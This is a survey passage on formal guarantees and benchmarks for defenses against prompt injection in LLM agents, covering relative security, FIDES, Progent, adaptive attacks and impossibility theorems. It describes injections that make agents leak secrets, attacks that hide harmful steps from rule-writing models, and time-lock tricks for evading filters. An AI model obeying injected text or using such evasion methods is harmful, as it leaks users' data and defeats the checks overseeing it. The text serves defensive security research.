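CaMeL's designers based their argument for its security on the system's structure, but they did not prove a theorem about it. They named formalization as an important direction for further work. A theorem would first require a precise definition of a leak.

### Noninterference

The classic definition of a system with no leaks is called noninterference. Choose an observer, such as an attacker who can send the agent emails and read its replies. For a run *r* of the agent, let Act(*r*) be everything the attacker sent and Obs(*r*) everything the attacker saw. Noninterference requires that, for any two runs *r*₁ and *r*₂ that may differ in the user's secrets,

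if Act(*r*₁) = Act(*r*₂), then Obs(*r*₁) = Obs(*r*₂)

If changing the secrets never changes what the attacker sees, the attacker can't learn anything about the secrets from what they see. Integrity can be defined in a similar way, by requiring that untrusted data never affect actions that only trusted data should control.

*On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (Dongol, 2026) explains why noninterference is too strict for a useful agent. Suppose an assistant answers emailed meeting requests with the user's free times, whoever sends them. An attacker can send a request too, and the reply will depend on the user's calendar, so the assistant violates noninterference by doing the job the user gave it. An agent that pays the amount printed on a bill violates the integrity version in the same way.

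The usual remedy is declassification, where someone writes a policy listing the information the system may release. Each task needs its own policy, so writing them for a general assistant is a lot of work. The policies also don't describe what an injection adds.

### Comparing the agent with one that never obeys

Dongol's alternative, relative security, compares the agent with an imaginary reference agent. Both follow the same plan under the same monitor, software that allows or denies each tool call. The only difference is that the reference agent's model never obeys untrusted text. The real agent is relatively secure if every leak it has also occurs in the reference agent.

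The idea comes from research on Spectre, the attack that revealed a gap in the seL4 proof. Spectre exploits processors that run instructions before it is clear whether the program needs them. In that research, the reference is a processor that runs everything in order.

Four small agents in Dongol's paper show how the definition works:

- **Leaky summarizer.** The agent looks up Alice's account number, reads an email and shows Alice a summary. It can also fetch web pages. An injected email makes it fetch an address on the attacker's site that contains the account number. The reference agent never fetches anything, so this is a new leak and the agent is insecure.
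- **Fenced summarizer.** The monitor takes away the fetch tool when the agent reads the email. The model still tries to fetch the page, but the monitor denies the call and the attacker sees nothing. The agent is secure.
- **Meeting reply.** The agent sends Alice's calendar to anyone who requests a meeting. An email that isn't a meeting request makes it send the calendar anyway. The attacker could have gotten the same calendar with a genuine request, so the agent is secure against this injection, even though the model obeyed it and Alice never authorized the reply.
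- **Reset code.** The same agent also holds a private reset code, and an injection makes it include the code in its reply. No email could make the reference agent do that, so the agent is insecure.

Formally, an agent leaks a pair of secrets (σ₁, σ₂) if it has two runs, one with each secret, in which the attacker sends the same things but sees something different. Relative security requires that

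{ pairs the real agent leaks } ⊆ { pairs the reference agent leaks }

where the matching runs start with the same memory and the same trusted inputs. The attacker's emails in the reference runs can be different from those in the real runs. That is why the meeting reply passes: a genuine request produces the same leak as the injection.

This freedom makes the definition too lenient in some cases. Suppose the task lets a stranger guess a secret and learn only whether the guess was right. For any two possible secrets, some guess would get different answers, so the reference agent already lets the stranger distinguish every pair. An injection that makes the real agent send the whole secret adds no new distinguishable pair, so the agent still counts as relatively secure. Dongol points this out and defines a stricter, uniform version, which the agent fails.

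### The fence theorem

A fence is a monitor that, when the agent first reads untrusted content, revokes every tool an injection could call. The fence theorem states that an agent with a fence is relatively secure for every plan and every untrusted text, as long as the agent never gets those tools back. Such an agent also satisfies the uniform version of relative security.

The proof starts from the fact that the real agent differs from the reference agent only when it makes an injected call. It can make one only after reading untrusted content, and by then the monitor has revoked the tools, so the monitor denies every injected call. The attacker can't see the denial, and the reference agent can wait while it happens. All the other steps are the same for both agents, so the attacker sees the same messages in the same order.

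The theorem covers a very gullible model, which may treat any text it has read as an order and may use any of the user's secrets in carrying it out. In return, it needs quite a few assumptions about everything else:

- A trusted planner writes the plan before anyone reads untrusted content, and trusted software carries it out.
- Every tool call and every read of untrusted content goes through the monitor.
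- Each injection causes a single tool call, and not a whole program of actions.
- The times at which the model obeys follow a schedule fixed in advance. They can't depend on the secrets or on the monitor's answers.
- The attacker sees neither the agent's refusals nor the timing of its steps, and can't write to any source that the agent treats as trusted.

The theorem also doesn't cover some leaks through the number of messages, because it compares only runs with the same number of visible calls between reads.

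The fence has to come before the agent reads untrusted content. In one of Dongol's examples, the agent reads an untrusted email, gives up its sending tool, and only then looks up a secret. An injection can still act in the gap between the email and the fence, when the agent's memory may already hold private data from an earlier session. An agent that handles one email after another also needs its tools back each time. If it gets them back while the previous email is still in the model's context, it leaks data. Dongol proves a version of the theorem in which the tools return only with a fresh session. This version assumes that the model doesn't go on obeying injections forever.

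Dongol applied the definition to 25 small agents and checked all the proofs in Isabelle/HOL, a program that verifies each step of a mathematical argument. The proofs run to about 31,600 lines, and Anthropic's Claude Code helped to write them. Ten of the agents are secure, nine leak, and the other six depend on what the attacker can see or on some further condition. Most of the plain "secure" verdicts cover only the one attack in the example. Several of the cases correspond to defenses that people use or have proposed:

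| Defense | Verdict |
|---|---|
| Alice approves the use of the sending tool | Leaks, because an injected message can use up the approval |
| Alice approves the exact message | Secure, unless the attacker can time the replies |
| The agent may send one message, and sends it before reading untrusted content | Secure against injected messages |
| The agent may send one message, but reads untrusted content first | Leaks, because the injected message can go out first |
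| Markers around untrusted text (spotlighting) | Leaks, unless the model respects the markers |
| CaMeL-style labels on the quarantined model's answers | Secure, unless the attacker can see refused requests |

The entry on spotlighting gives the informal argument that the agent is secure if the model respects the markers. The entry openly states this assumption about the model, but the assumption is weak. No theorem about the surrounding software can prove that a real model will respect the markers.

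Relative security doesn't apply to agents whose model chooses each tool call after seeing the result of the last one, because they have no fixed plan to give to a reference agent. The email assistant at the start of this reference is one of them. Dongol also leaves out hijacking, in which an injection causes a harmful action without leaking anything. This could include a payment to the attacker's account. A fence that covers the payment tool would still block the payment, but a verdict of "secure" for some other defense doesn't rule it out. Dongol's scope also excludes systems of several agents, mistakes by the planner, and tools whose answers depend on the query, such as a search engine run by the attacker.

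### FIDES and the LLMbda calculus

FIDES, which Costa and colleagues developed at Microsoft, handles agents that choose their next step as they go. Its labels cover both integrity and confidentiality. Under the confidentiality labels, if Ann and Bob may read one document and Bob and Carol may read another, only Bob may read a text based on both.

In a basic agent with such labels, one untrusted email in the model's context makes the whole context untrusted, and the policy then forbids any consequential action. FIDES delays this by storing the email in a variable that the model can pass to a tool without reading it. If the model needs a fact from the email, a quarantined model extracts it in a fixed format, such as yes or no. With suitable policies, FIDES stopped every attack in AgentDojo. On average, it also completed 8% more tasks with GPT-4o, and 16% more with OpenAI's o1, than a basic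 planner under policy enforcement.

FIDES's confidentiality labels guarantee explicit secrecy, which is weaker than noninterference. Explicit secrecy covers copying a secret into a message, but not cases where a secret determines whether the agent sends a message at all.

Garby and colleagues proved a form of noninterference for a much wider class of agents. Their LLMbda calculus is a small programming language for writing agents. A program in it can prompt a model, start a separate conversation, clear the context and run code that the model writes. Every value carries a label, and every step passes the labels on. The theorem covers all programs in the language, including those that a model writes while the agent is running. Because models' answers vary randomly, the theorem is about the probabilities of what an observer sees. Like most such results, it does not rule out leaks through whether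 a program finishes.

The team checked its proofs in Lean, another proof checker. Unusually, the proofs apply to the interpreter that runs the agent and calls the model, so no separate implementation can differ from the mathematics. CaMeL's tracking rules are defined only by its Python code, and Garby and colleagues found that this code fails to track labels in some places.

Strict noninterference would still prevent the agent from paying a bill that it reads from a file. The calculus therefore has a command called endorse that lets a program declare a piece of untrusted data trustworthy. A second theorem limits the possible damage by guaranteeing that endorsing data for integrity doesn't weaken the protection of secrets. In the test agent, the planning model decides what to endorse before any outside text can influence that decision.

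With GPT-5.2, this agent completed 75% of the banking tasks without an attack, twice CaMeL's rate with policy checks on. Across three models, two of 1,296 attacked runs failed. In both, the user had told the agent to make a payment as described in a text file, and the attacker had replaced its contents. Without the endorse command, the software blocks this attack but also refuses some legitimate tasks. Completion rates on the two models tested this way fell from 75% to 62.5% and from 65% to 54%. Garby and colleagues report that CaMeL's one serious failure was the same payment task. They reasonably treat such cases as a limit of information-flow control in general, because labels can't be used to distinguish an honest file from a forged one when the user relies on the file for the payee.

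### Where a valid proof stops protecting

All these systems need someone to label which sources are trustworthy. Narisetty and colleagues call this the under-specified foundation of the whole approach. If a user pastes in text from a stranger, software that trusts the user's words will label that text as trusted. A developer may also forget to label a source, and the deployed version of FIDES treats unlabeled sources as trusted. Dongol notes that even a user's own calendar isn't a trusted source if outsiders can add invitations to it. When a label is wrong, the proof is still valid but no longer describes the system people are using.

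A policy can also permit the wrong thing. If a rule lets the agent pay anyone, rather than only known suppliers, the software will still enforce it. Enforcement is harder when the policy depends on a judgment that ordinary code can't make, such as whether a document contains personal data. *Efficient and Sound Probabilistic Verification for AI Agents* (Solko-Breslin, Mudrakarta and colleagues, 2026) studies policies that rely on fallible detectors. Suppose a detector gives one message a 45% chance of mentioning a secret project and another a 25% chance. A monitor that judges each message separately and blocks anything above 50% would let an agent send both. But the chance that at least one of them mentions the project could be as high as 70%, depending on how the two are related. The paper's method computes a sound upper bound on the overall risk without assuming that the detector's errors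 are independent.

The bound assumes that the detector's errors don't depend on the attacker. Solko-Breslin and colleagues say this could hold if the detector reads only trusted text or is robust to attack, but they don't check this in the paper. Nasr and colleagues broke detectors in their study, which suggests that the assumption often fails when an attacker writes the text. When it fails, the bound has the same defect as MELON's.

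An injection can also do harm without causing any forbidden action. The quarantined model may return a false summary, which the user then believes. CaMeL's stated goals exclude such attacks, and monitoring tool calls does not prevent them. A misleading summary of a newsletter is a nuisance, but a misleading summary of a contract could do more harm than a stolen email.

Finally, side channels reveal information through something other than the content of a message, such as its timing or whether an error occurs. CaMeL's designers demonstrated two against their own system. Garby and colleagues describe another in CaMeL's retry mechanism, which is outside the code that tracks labels. Closing these channels tends to make the monitor larger and stricter, and therefore harder to check and less convenient to use.

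### Proving that a useless agent is secure

A monitor that denies every tool call satisfies relative security. The reference agent runs under the same monitor and loses the same abilities, so comparing the two doesn't reveal the loss. Dongol's agent with CaMeL-style labels is a less extreme example. It is secure because it refuses to send any private data to the attacker, including the honest reply that the user wanted. Task completion therefore has to be measured separately.

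AgentDyn is a benchmark with more open-ended tasks than AgentDojo. According to Ma and colleagues, its developers found that CaMeL had an attack success rate of zero on every model, but also a utility of zero. Ma and colleagues left CaMeL out of their own AgentDyn tests because it needs detailed policies for each group of tools.

A strict policy also helps less as models get better at resisting simple attacks. *aiAuthZ* (2026) tested a gateway that checks tool calls on AgentDojo's banking suite with two current models. Neither model carried out any of the injected tasks even without a defense, so the gateway could not lower the attack success rate. But it blocked a legitimate first payment to a new payee, which reduced utility from 100% to 80% on both models. The test covered only 20 task-injection pairs and one well-known fixed attack. The gateway might have stopped some injected tasks if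 the attack had been stronger.

### Tests of Progent

*Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) checks tool calls against rules about which tools the agent may use and with which arguments, and blocks any call that no rule allows. It is a module that sits between an existing agent and its tools, so developers don't have to rebuild the agent as they would for CaMeL.

A language model writes the rules from the user's request. It can revise them as the agent works, for example when a to-do list shows that the agent will have to post a message. The model has to read untrusted text to do this, so an injection might persuade it to allow too much. Progent therefore uses an SMT solver, a program that settles logical questions exactly, to compare the old and new rules. Let *A*(*P*) be the set of tool calls that the rules *P* allow. Progent adopts new rules *P*′ automatically only if

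*A*(*P*′) ⊆ *A*(*P*)

so that they allow nothing new. Any expansion needs approval. Shi and colleagues call the resulting guarantee monotonic confinement: the agent's permissions can't grow without approval, even if the attacker completely controls the model that proposes the rules.

On AgentDojo with GPT-4o, Progent reduced the attack success rate from 39.9% to 1.0%, with little change in utility. Shi and colleagues had the software approve every expansion of permissions automatically, to imitate a careless user. This is a harsh setting, but it also left the theorem giving no protection, since permissions could grow whenever the model proposed it. The 1.0% mostly reflects how well GPT-4o wrote the rules. Rules based on the user's request alone, with no later changes, had already reduced the rate to 2.5%.

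When a person reviewed the first set of rules and every expansion, no attack succeeded. Only 6% of the updates were expansions, so the reviewer had little to do. On a second benchmark, where approval was again automatic, the attack success rate fell from 70.3% to 3.9%. Most of the attacks that still succeeded used tools whose names and descriptions closely resembled those of tools the task needed. Shi and colleagues doubt that people could tell such tools apart without knowing beforehand which ones to trust.

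These figures come from fixed attacks, which had also made the in-band defenses look strong. Shi and colleagues also tried adaptive attacks on the model that updates the rules. Narisetty and colleagues report that these attacks succeeded roughly 0.5% to 4.2% of the time.

Narisetty and colleagues then ran their own test, using a small open model, Qwen2.5-7B, both as the agent and to write the rules. Progent reduced the average attack success rate across three groups of tasks from 25.8% to 4.2%. They also wrote an adaptive attack that presented the harmful action as an ordinary, already approved step, to try to get the rule-writing model to allow it. This attack succeeded in 2.6% of cases.

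The test was very small. It used the first eight user tasks from each of the three groups and a single handwritten attack template that the team did not optimize. In one group, no attack worked even without a defense, so the comparison depends on the other two. The team ran each of the 112 pairs of task and injection in those two groups three times. By the reported rates, the fixed attack succeeded against Progent about 17 times and the adaptive attack about 13 times. The adaptive wording may also have weakened the attack, because text that sounds harmless to the rule-writing model is less likely to make the agent act. Narisetty and colleagues acknowledge these limits and call the result a preliminary data point. Meanwhile, the share of users' tasks completed under attack fell from 45% to 27%, and the defended agent made about 15 times as many calls to a language model per task.

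The newer test by Ma and colleagues is much larger. In AutoDojo, a language model rewrites an injection over six rounds and is given only each version's success rate. With no defense, its attacks succeeded in 52.4% of cases on GPT-4o-mini. PIGuard, the detector, had stopped all of the fixed attacks but let through 28.0% of the adaptive ones, while Progent let through 7.7% of them. Five defenses had kept the fixed attack's success rate very low on this model, and AutoDojo did clearly better than the fixed attack against all of them except Progent.

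DRIFT's results help explain why. DRIFT also restricts the agent to a plan based on the user's request, but it relies on a language model to judge instructions while the agent is working. AutoDojo raised the attack success rate against it from 2.6% to 6.4% on GPT-4o-mini and from 3.9% to 9.0% on Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash. On GPT-4o-mini, DRIFT still did much better than the Protect AI detector (15.4%) and PIGuard. On Gemini 2.5 Flash, however, PIGuard's rate was only 4.6%, about half of DRIFT's. Putting a model inside an out-of-band defense seems to bring back some of the weakness of in-band defenses, though much less when fixed rules limit the effects of the model's mistakes.

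Some of this security comes from blocking actions the user wants. When a user asks the agent to do everything on a to-do list, Progent and DRIFT often allow only tools that read data, which blocks injected payments but also any payment on the list. Progent lowered utility by at most 7 percentage points on AgentDojo. On AgentDyn, with no attack, the two models that Ma and colleagues tested completed 46.7% and 36.7% of tasks without Progent, and fewer than 7% with it.

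AutoDojo's attacker is also weaker than the one Nasr and colleagues used, because it doesn't know which defense it faces. To save money, Ma and colleagues developed the attacks against versions of Progent and DRIFT that used a cheaper helper model, and they describe the success rates as a lower bound. Narisetty and colleagues' attacker knew the defense but had only one handwritten template. Neither test combined full knowledge of the defense with a large search for attacks. Narisetty and colleagues suggest the next test use an attack that reaches its goal entirely through tool calls the rules already allow.

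## Theorems that say no complete defense exists

Even the out-of-band systems let some attacks through or block things the user wants. Several teams have tried to prove that such failures are unavoidable for a whole class of defenses. A proof could save researchers from looking for a defense that can't exist, but it would apply only to systems that meet its assumptions, and many real defenses don't.

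### The defense trilemma

Bhatt, Munshi and colleagues (2026), in *The Defense Trilemma*, study wrappers, which are programs that rewrite each prompt before the model reads it. They prove that no wrapper can have all of these properties:

- It is continuous, so similar prompts get similar rewrites.
- It preserves utility, in the strict sense that it leaves every safe prompt unchanged.
- It is complete, so the model's response to every rewritten prompt is safe.

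Let *X* be the set of prompts, and let *f*(*x*) measure how badly the model behaves when it receives the prompt *x*. A prompt is safe if *f*(*x*) is below a threshold τ, unsafe if it is above τ, and on the boundary if it equals τ. The wrapper is a function *D* that takes a prompt and returns a prompt.

In the simplest example, the prompts are the numbers from 0 to 1, *f*(*x*) = *x* and τ = 0.5. The proof then takes three steps:

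1. The wrapper leaves safe prompts unchanged, so *D*(0.49) = 0.49, *D*(0.499) = 0.499, and so on.
2. As *x* approaches 0.5 from below, *D*(*x*) also approaches 0.5. Since *D* is continuous, *D*(0.5) = 0.5.
3. The prompt 0.5 therefore gets through unchanged. Its score is not below the threshold, so the wrapper isn't complete.

The general proof works the same way. The prompts that a continuous wrapper leaves unchanged form a closed set, meaning it includes every point its members come arbitrarily close to. This set contains all the safe prompts. If *X* is connected (all in one piece) and contains both safe and unsafe prompts, the safe prompts come arbitrarily close to some prompt that isn't safe. That prompt scores exactly τ, and the wrapper leaves it unchanged because the set of unchanged prompts is closed.

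Bhatt and colleagues checked their proofs in Lean, so any doubts concern the premises and what the result means in practice, which may be very little. In the example, a wrapper could turn every *x* above 0.5 into 1 − *x*. That wrapper is continuous, leaves safe prompts alone, makes every unsafe prompt safe and fails only at the point 0.5.

### Do real defenses meet the premises?

Real prompts are discrete strings of tokens, so the space they form isn't connected and the proof doesn't apply to it. Bhatt and colleagues give the example of a space with one safe prompt and one unsafe prompt, where a wrapper that replaces the unsafe prompt with the safe one has all three properties. They respond that a continuous surface can pass through any finite set of observed scores, and that the theorem holds for every such surface. This is true, but the boundary point may then lie between real prompts,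 where no attacker can type it.

Bhatt and colleagues also prove that, for finite sets of prompts, a complete wrapper that leaves safe prompts alone must give two different prompts the same rewrite. This is because it turns some unsafe prompt into a safe prompt *s* and also leaves *s* unchanged. The overlap is hardly a defect, since a wrapper can sensibly replace every attack with the same harmless text. Bhatt and colleagues accept that such a defense works by destroying information. Anyone looking for attacks should therefore check the original prompts, because the attacks no longer appear in the rewritten ones.

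A defense may also refuse a prompt instead of rewriting it slightly. In the example, the wrapper could leave everything below 0.5 alone and turn everything else into 0. This wrapper is complete and preserves utility, but it isn't continuous because its output jumps at 0.5. Detectors that either pass or block a text behave the same way. Bhatt and colleagues explicitly exclude hard blocklists and discrete classifiers, along with output filters, human review, special training and changes to the model's architecture. Those exclusions cover most of the defenses discussed so far, including out-of-band ones such as CaMeL. Spotlighting and prompt sandwiching do rewrite prompts, but they add text to safe prompts too.

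The theorem still holds if the wrapper may reword safe prompts without changing their scores, but it fails if those scores may change even slightly. When they may change by up to ε, Bhatt and colleagues prove only that some boundary prompt still scores at least τ − ε after rewriting. That doesn't rule out a complete defense, because a score just below τ is safe. In the example, a wrapper could leave numbers up to 0.49 alone and turn all larger ones into 0.49. This wrapper is continuous and complete, and it changes no safe score by more than 0.01.

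Finally, a boundary prompt may do little harm. Bhatt and colleagues call the theorem "true but harmless" when the model's behavior at the threshold amounts to a polite refusal. They had earlier measured how badly several models behave on different kinds of prompts. GPT-5 Mini's worst score was 0.50, so with a threshold of 0.5 it had no unsafe prompts and the theorem didn't apply. In a later run they used a threshold of 0.3, and 7 of the 14 kinds of prompt they scored were unsafe.

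### When a whole region stays unsafe

A stronger theorem in the same paper gives conditions under which a wrapper leaves a whole region of prompts unsafe. It starts from the boundary prompt *z* that the wrapper can't change, and it needs three more quantities:

- *K* limits how far the wrapper can spread prompts apart. Two prompts at distance *d* end up at most *Kd* apart.
- ℓ is the most that the score changes per unit of distance that the wrapper moves a prompt.
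- *G* is how steeply the score rises from *z* into the unsafe region.

Take an unsafe prompt at distance *d* from *z*. The wrapper must put it within *Kd* of *z*, so it can move it by at most (*K* + 1)*d*. That lowers its score by at most ℓ(*K* + 1)*d*. If

*G* > ℓ(*K* + 1)

then close to *z* the score rises faster than the wrapper can lower it, and some prompts remain unsafe. They fill a region with positive volume, which an attacker is much more likely to find than a single point.

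The condition is demanding because it requires the wrapper to move prompts in directions where the score changes slowly. If the wrapper moves them in the steepest direction, ℓ is large and the condition fails. In the one-dimensional example, it fails for every wrapper that changes any prompt.

Bhatt and colleagues tested the theorem on GPT-3.5 Turbo. They sorted prompts into a grid by how indirectly they asked for harmful content and how much they appealed to authority. Of the 82 cells they filled, 66 were unsafe. They designed a smooth wrapper that moved prompts almost at right angles to the direction that would lower the score fastest. The theorem predicted that three particular cells would stay unsafe, and they did, along with many others. On the same grid, a wrapper that could jump up to eight steps left no unsafe cells. The theorem doesn't apply to that wrapper because it isn't continuous.

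Both wrappers were only movements on the grid, and rewriting real prompts would be harder. The prompts asked for harmful content, so the experiment tested jailbreaks, although the paper's subtitle refers to prompt injection.

### Earlier theorems about jailbreaks and filters

Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023), in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*, asked whether training can protect a model by making bad behavior very rare. They treat the model as a mixture of a well-behaved part and an ill-behaved part, where the ill-behaved part has a small weight α. Each sentence typical of the ill-behaved part shifts the mixture toward it, much as evidence shifts a probability. Suppose the ill-behaved part's average behavior score never rises above some negative level γ, whatever the prompt. Then there is a prompt that brings the whole model's average below γ + ε, and its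 length in sentences is

(1/β) · ( log(1/α) + log(1/ε) + log 4 )

where β measures how much each sentence distinguishes the two parts. Because of the logarithm, making bad behavior a million times rarer adds only about 14/β sentences. For Meta's Llama 2 13B chat model, Wolf and colleagues estimated β at about 20 and found that roughly three sentences were enough.

The theorem assumes that the two parts stay distinguishable, that the ill-behaved part stays bad whatever the prompt, and that the model's weights are fixed. People sometimes overstate it as a proof that a prompt can elicit any behavior of nonzero probability. It is mainly about jailbreaks, because each sentence counts as good or bad regardless of who asked for it. A second theorem comes closer to prompt injection by adding a protective text at the start of the prompt, as a developer might. The length of the attack then grows in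 proportion to the length of that text, but the proof requires further assumptions about the two parts.

Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues (2023), in *LLM Censorship*, consider a filter that permits or forbids a model's output based on its meaning. They assume that the model can apply any reversible encoding the user describes, and that the user can decode the result. The filter must then forbid encoded versions of a forbidden text too. But any harmless-looking output could be an encoded forbidden text, so a filter that doesn't know the user's encoding must permit everything or forbid everything. Real models make mistakes with complicated encodings, and the strict result doesn't cover a filter that also sees the prompt. The theorem is about jailbreaks, where the user wants the forbidden text. It also bears on prompt injection when a filter has to recognize private data in messages that an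 attacker will receive, but it doesn't affect a rule that checks only the recipient's address.

Glukhov and colleagues also apply Rice's theorem, which implies that no algorithm can decide, for every possible program, whether its behavior is permissible. They concede that the theorem doesn't strictly apply to real computers, because their memory is limited.

Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025), in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, prove a limit on filters that run much faster than the model they protect. The proof uses time-lock puzzles, which are quick to create but slow to solve. In one such puzzle, the solver must find the remainder when *r* raised to the power 2^*t* is divided by *n*, the product of two secret primes. Whoever chose the primes can take a shortcut, but as far as cryptographers know, everyone else has to do *t* squarings in a row. An attacker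 can lock a harmful request in a puzzle and disguise the puzzle as the random word choices in an innocent-looking prompt. A filter without enough time to solve the puzzle can't distinguish this prompt from an innocent one. The theorem only guarantees that this works for some model, and the model in the proof looks for such puzzles, solves them and follows the requests inside. Ball and colleagues acknowledge that this model may seem contrived.

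Ball and colleagues write about harmful content, but their argument would also apply to a filter that screens emails for an agent with such a model. Their assumption that the filter is fast is less natural for agents. They argue that anyone who had a filter as powerful as the model could use the filter in its place, yet MELON already runs the agent's own model a second time to check for injections. They also have theorems about stronger prompt filters, but in those the model cooperates with the attacker through a cryptographic key. The detectors in the twelve-defense study missed injections that read like routine office notes, so cryptography isn't what currently limits these detectors.

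### The missing boundary

A more direct argument is the familiar one that nothing inside current models enforces a boundary between instructions and data.

Zverev, Abdelnabi and colleagues (2024), in *Can LLMs Separate Instructions from Data?*, measured how well models make this distinction. Each of the 9,160 items in their dataset has a task, some data and a small unrelated request called a probe. In one item, the task is to judge the sentiment of a text about a product launch, and the probe asks what a group of crows is called. If the answer contains the word "murder", the model has carried out the probe. The researchers ran each item twice, once with the probe among the instructions and once with it in the data. The separation score is based only on the items where the model carries out the probe as an instruction. It is the share of those items where the model doesn't carry out the probe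 when it is in the data.

A perfect score is 1, and none of the tested models scored high. Better prompts and fine-tuning either helped little or reduced utility. The probes were harmless and nobody had optimized them, so the models were confusing instructions with data even without an attacker. The models date from 2024 or earlier, so the scores don't describe current ones.

The missing boundary is partly a design choice. A model normally converts a token into the same list of numbers, its embedding, wherever the token comes from. *ASIDE* (Zverev, Kortukov and colleagues, 2025) rotated the embeddings of data tokens by 90 degrees, then fine-tuned the models on ordinary tasks that included no attacks. The surrounding software decides which tokens are data, so an attacker who writes the outside text can't forge the label. Separation scores rose by 12 to 44 percentage points, depending on the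 model. The average success rate of fixed attacks fell from 14.7% to 4.9% on one benchmark, but only from 45% to 36% on another.

Pant, Lohani and Kumar (2026), in *On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models*, turned the informal argument into a theorem. One part of it concerns guessing from a model's internal state whether a piece of text came from a trusted source. If trusted and untrusted sources are equally likely, even the best guesser is wrong with probability

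½ (1 − TV)

where TV, the total variation distance, is 1 if the two sources never produce the same state and 0 if their states are distributed identically. A word such as "help" has the same embedding in a system prompt and in an email, so TV is below 1 for ordinary embeddings. In later layers, the surrounding text also affects the state, and there Pant and colleagues simply assume that the two sources overlap. A skeptic would dispute exactly that. The results of *ASIDE* also suggest that recognizing the source isn't the whole problem. Its rotation marks every data token from the first layer, and attacks still succeed.

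The theorem's security property doesn't fit prompt injection well either. Pant and colleagues require that decisions about tool calls depend only on what untrusted text means, not on its encoding. A model that obeyed every order in every email, however encoded, would meet this requirement, while one that refused some harmless requests because of their encoding would violate it. So proving that a model can't guarantee the property doesn't prove that an injection will work. Pant and colleagues exclude systems in which outside software authorizes tool calls, and they don't claim partial defenses are useless.

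### Claims that the agent can't check

Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian give an argument that doesn't depend on how models work. In their refund email, the department head's approval may be real or forged, and the agent has no way to check. The agent observes the same things in both cases, so it must pay with the same probability *p*. It then pays the forger with probability *p* and refuses the honest employee with probability 1 − *p*. These two error rates add to 1, so lowering one raises the other by the same amount.

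The theorem applies directly to prompt injection, and it covers out-of-band software as well as models. It doesn't show that such pairs of cases always exist. An agent can tell the two apart if it can verify a digital signature, look in the finance system or ask the user. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian expect the problem to grow as agents become more autonomous, because each check covers only some claims and attackers can keep inventing new claims. That forecast is plausible, but it depends on how people will use agents. A company can avoid much of the problem by letting its agent act only on claims it can check, though this makes the agent less useful.

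### Unsolvable but perhaps manageable

Many practitioners don't expect a complete solution either. In the UK National Cyber Security Centre's post of December 8, 2025, David C sees "a good chance" that nobody will ever properly mitigate prompt injection the way parameterized queries mitigated SQL injection, and advises readers to beware of products that claim to stop it. Two weeks later, OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025), about the company's browser agent, called the problem "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'" and compared it to online scams. Both argue without a theorem, David C from how models process text and OpenAI from experience with its own agent and the history of fraud.

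An attack can be possible in principle but too rare or difficult to matter. Anyone could break a standard cipher by guessing the key, but a 128-bit key has about 3 × 10³⁸ possible values, so guessing is impractical. Most of the theorems above show at best that some failure exists, not how long an attacker would need to find it. Wolf and colleagues do put an upper limit on how long the attack needs to be, and their result is discouraging because that limit grows so slowly as bad behavior becomes rarer.

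OpenAI argues that it can keep making attacks harder and more expensive by finding them first and training its agent against them. David C points out that attackers will probably have to refine an attack before it works, so a company that monitors failed tool calls may catch them early. To limit what a successful attack can achieve, he also recommends giving a model no more privileges than the person whose text it is processing, a rule that came out of a conversation between Willison and Baibhav Bista.

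The success rate a defender can tolerate depends on how often attackers can try. If one injected email in a million worked, someone who sent ten million could expect about ten successes. Prompt injection also has no equivalent of a cipher's key length, which lets a defender calculate in advance how much work an attack would take. OpenAI's post describes a newly trained agent and stronger safeguards around it, but gives no attack success rates from before or after the update, so outsiders can't tell how much harder attacks became.

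## Fixed benchmarks and the attack success rate

Most published success rates for attacks on agents come from static benchmarks, which take few resources to run and are easy for others to repeat. The usual choice is AgentDojo, which Li, Wen and colleagues (2026) describe in *AgentDyn* as one of the most prevalent benchmarks for agent security. How strongly a near-zero attack success rate on AgentDojo supports a defense depends on how the benchmark produces that rate.

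### How AgentDojo works

Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues (2024) built four simulated environments for *AgentDojo*: a bank, a travel agency, a Slack workspace, and an office suite with email, calendar and cloud storage. Each has its own tools and invented data, and the software tracks every change the agent makes. The first version had 97 user tasks (legitimate requests) and 27 injection tasks (attackers' goals).

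Each security test pairs a user task with an injection task. In the bank, for example, the user may ask the agent to pay a bill stored in a text file, while the attacker wants as much money as possible sent to another account. The test then runs like this:

1. The software sets the bank to its starting state and puts the injected text in a place that an outsider could realistically control. The developers recorded the tool calls that each user task requires, so they know which data the agent will read.
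2. The agent receives the user's request and calls tools until it gives a final answer.
3. A short program written for the user task looks at the answer and compares the bank's state before and after, to decide whether the agent did what the user asked.
4. A second program checks whether the agent did what the attacker wanted.

Some other benchmarks have a language model judge the outcome. Debenedetti's team avoided this because an injection that takes over the agent might take over the judge too.

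The checks produce three scores. Benign utility is the share of user tasks that the agent completes when there is no attack. Utility under attack is the share of pairs in which it completes the user's task without harmful side effects. The targeted ASR is the share of pairs in which the attacker achieves their goal.

Every check gives a yes or a no, so a partly successful attack counts as a failure. One injection task in the travel environment tells the agent to book the most expensive hotel in Paris and email the user's personal information to the attacker. OpenAI's GPT-4o often did only one of the two, and the ASR for this task was 0%, even though a user with an unwanted hotel booking would probably not consider the defense successful.

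A model can also get a low ASR because it is incompetent. Debenedetti and colleagues found that more capable models tended to be easier to attack, probably because weaker ones often tried the attacker's task and failed. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (Hofer, Debenedetti and Tramèr, 2026) describes a useful control, in which AgentDojo gives the model each injection task as an ordinary user request to check whether the model can do it at all. By then the benchmark had grown to more than 900 pairs.

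AgentDojo's developers never meant the benchmark to be static, and they made it simple to add new attacks. They warned that it is extremely easy to build a defense that stops any particular attack without being robust. Ma and colleagues point out that most papers on defenses have nevertheless used the handwritten attacks that came with AgentDojo.

### What the rate averages over

AgentDojo combines every user task with every injection task in the same environment. For the first version, this gives 629 pairs:

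| Environment | User tasks | Injection tasks | Pairs | Share of all pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Office suite | 40 | 6 | 240 | 38% |
| Bank | 16 | 9 | 144 | 23% |
| Travel agency | 20 | 7 | 140 | 22% |
| Slack | 21 | 5 | 105 | 17% |

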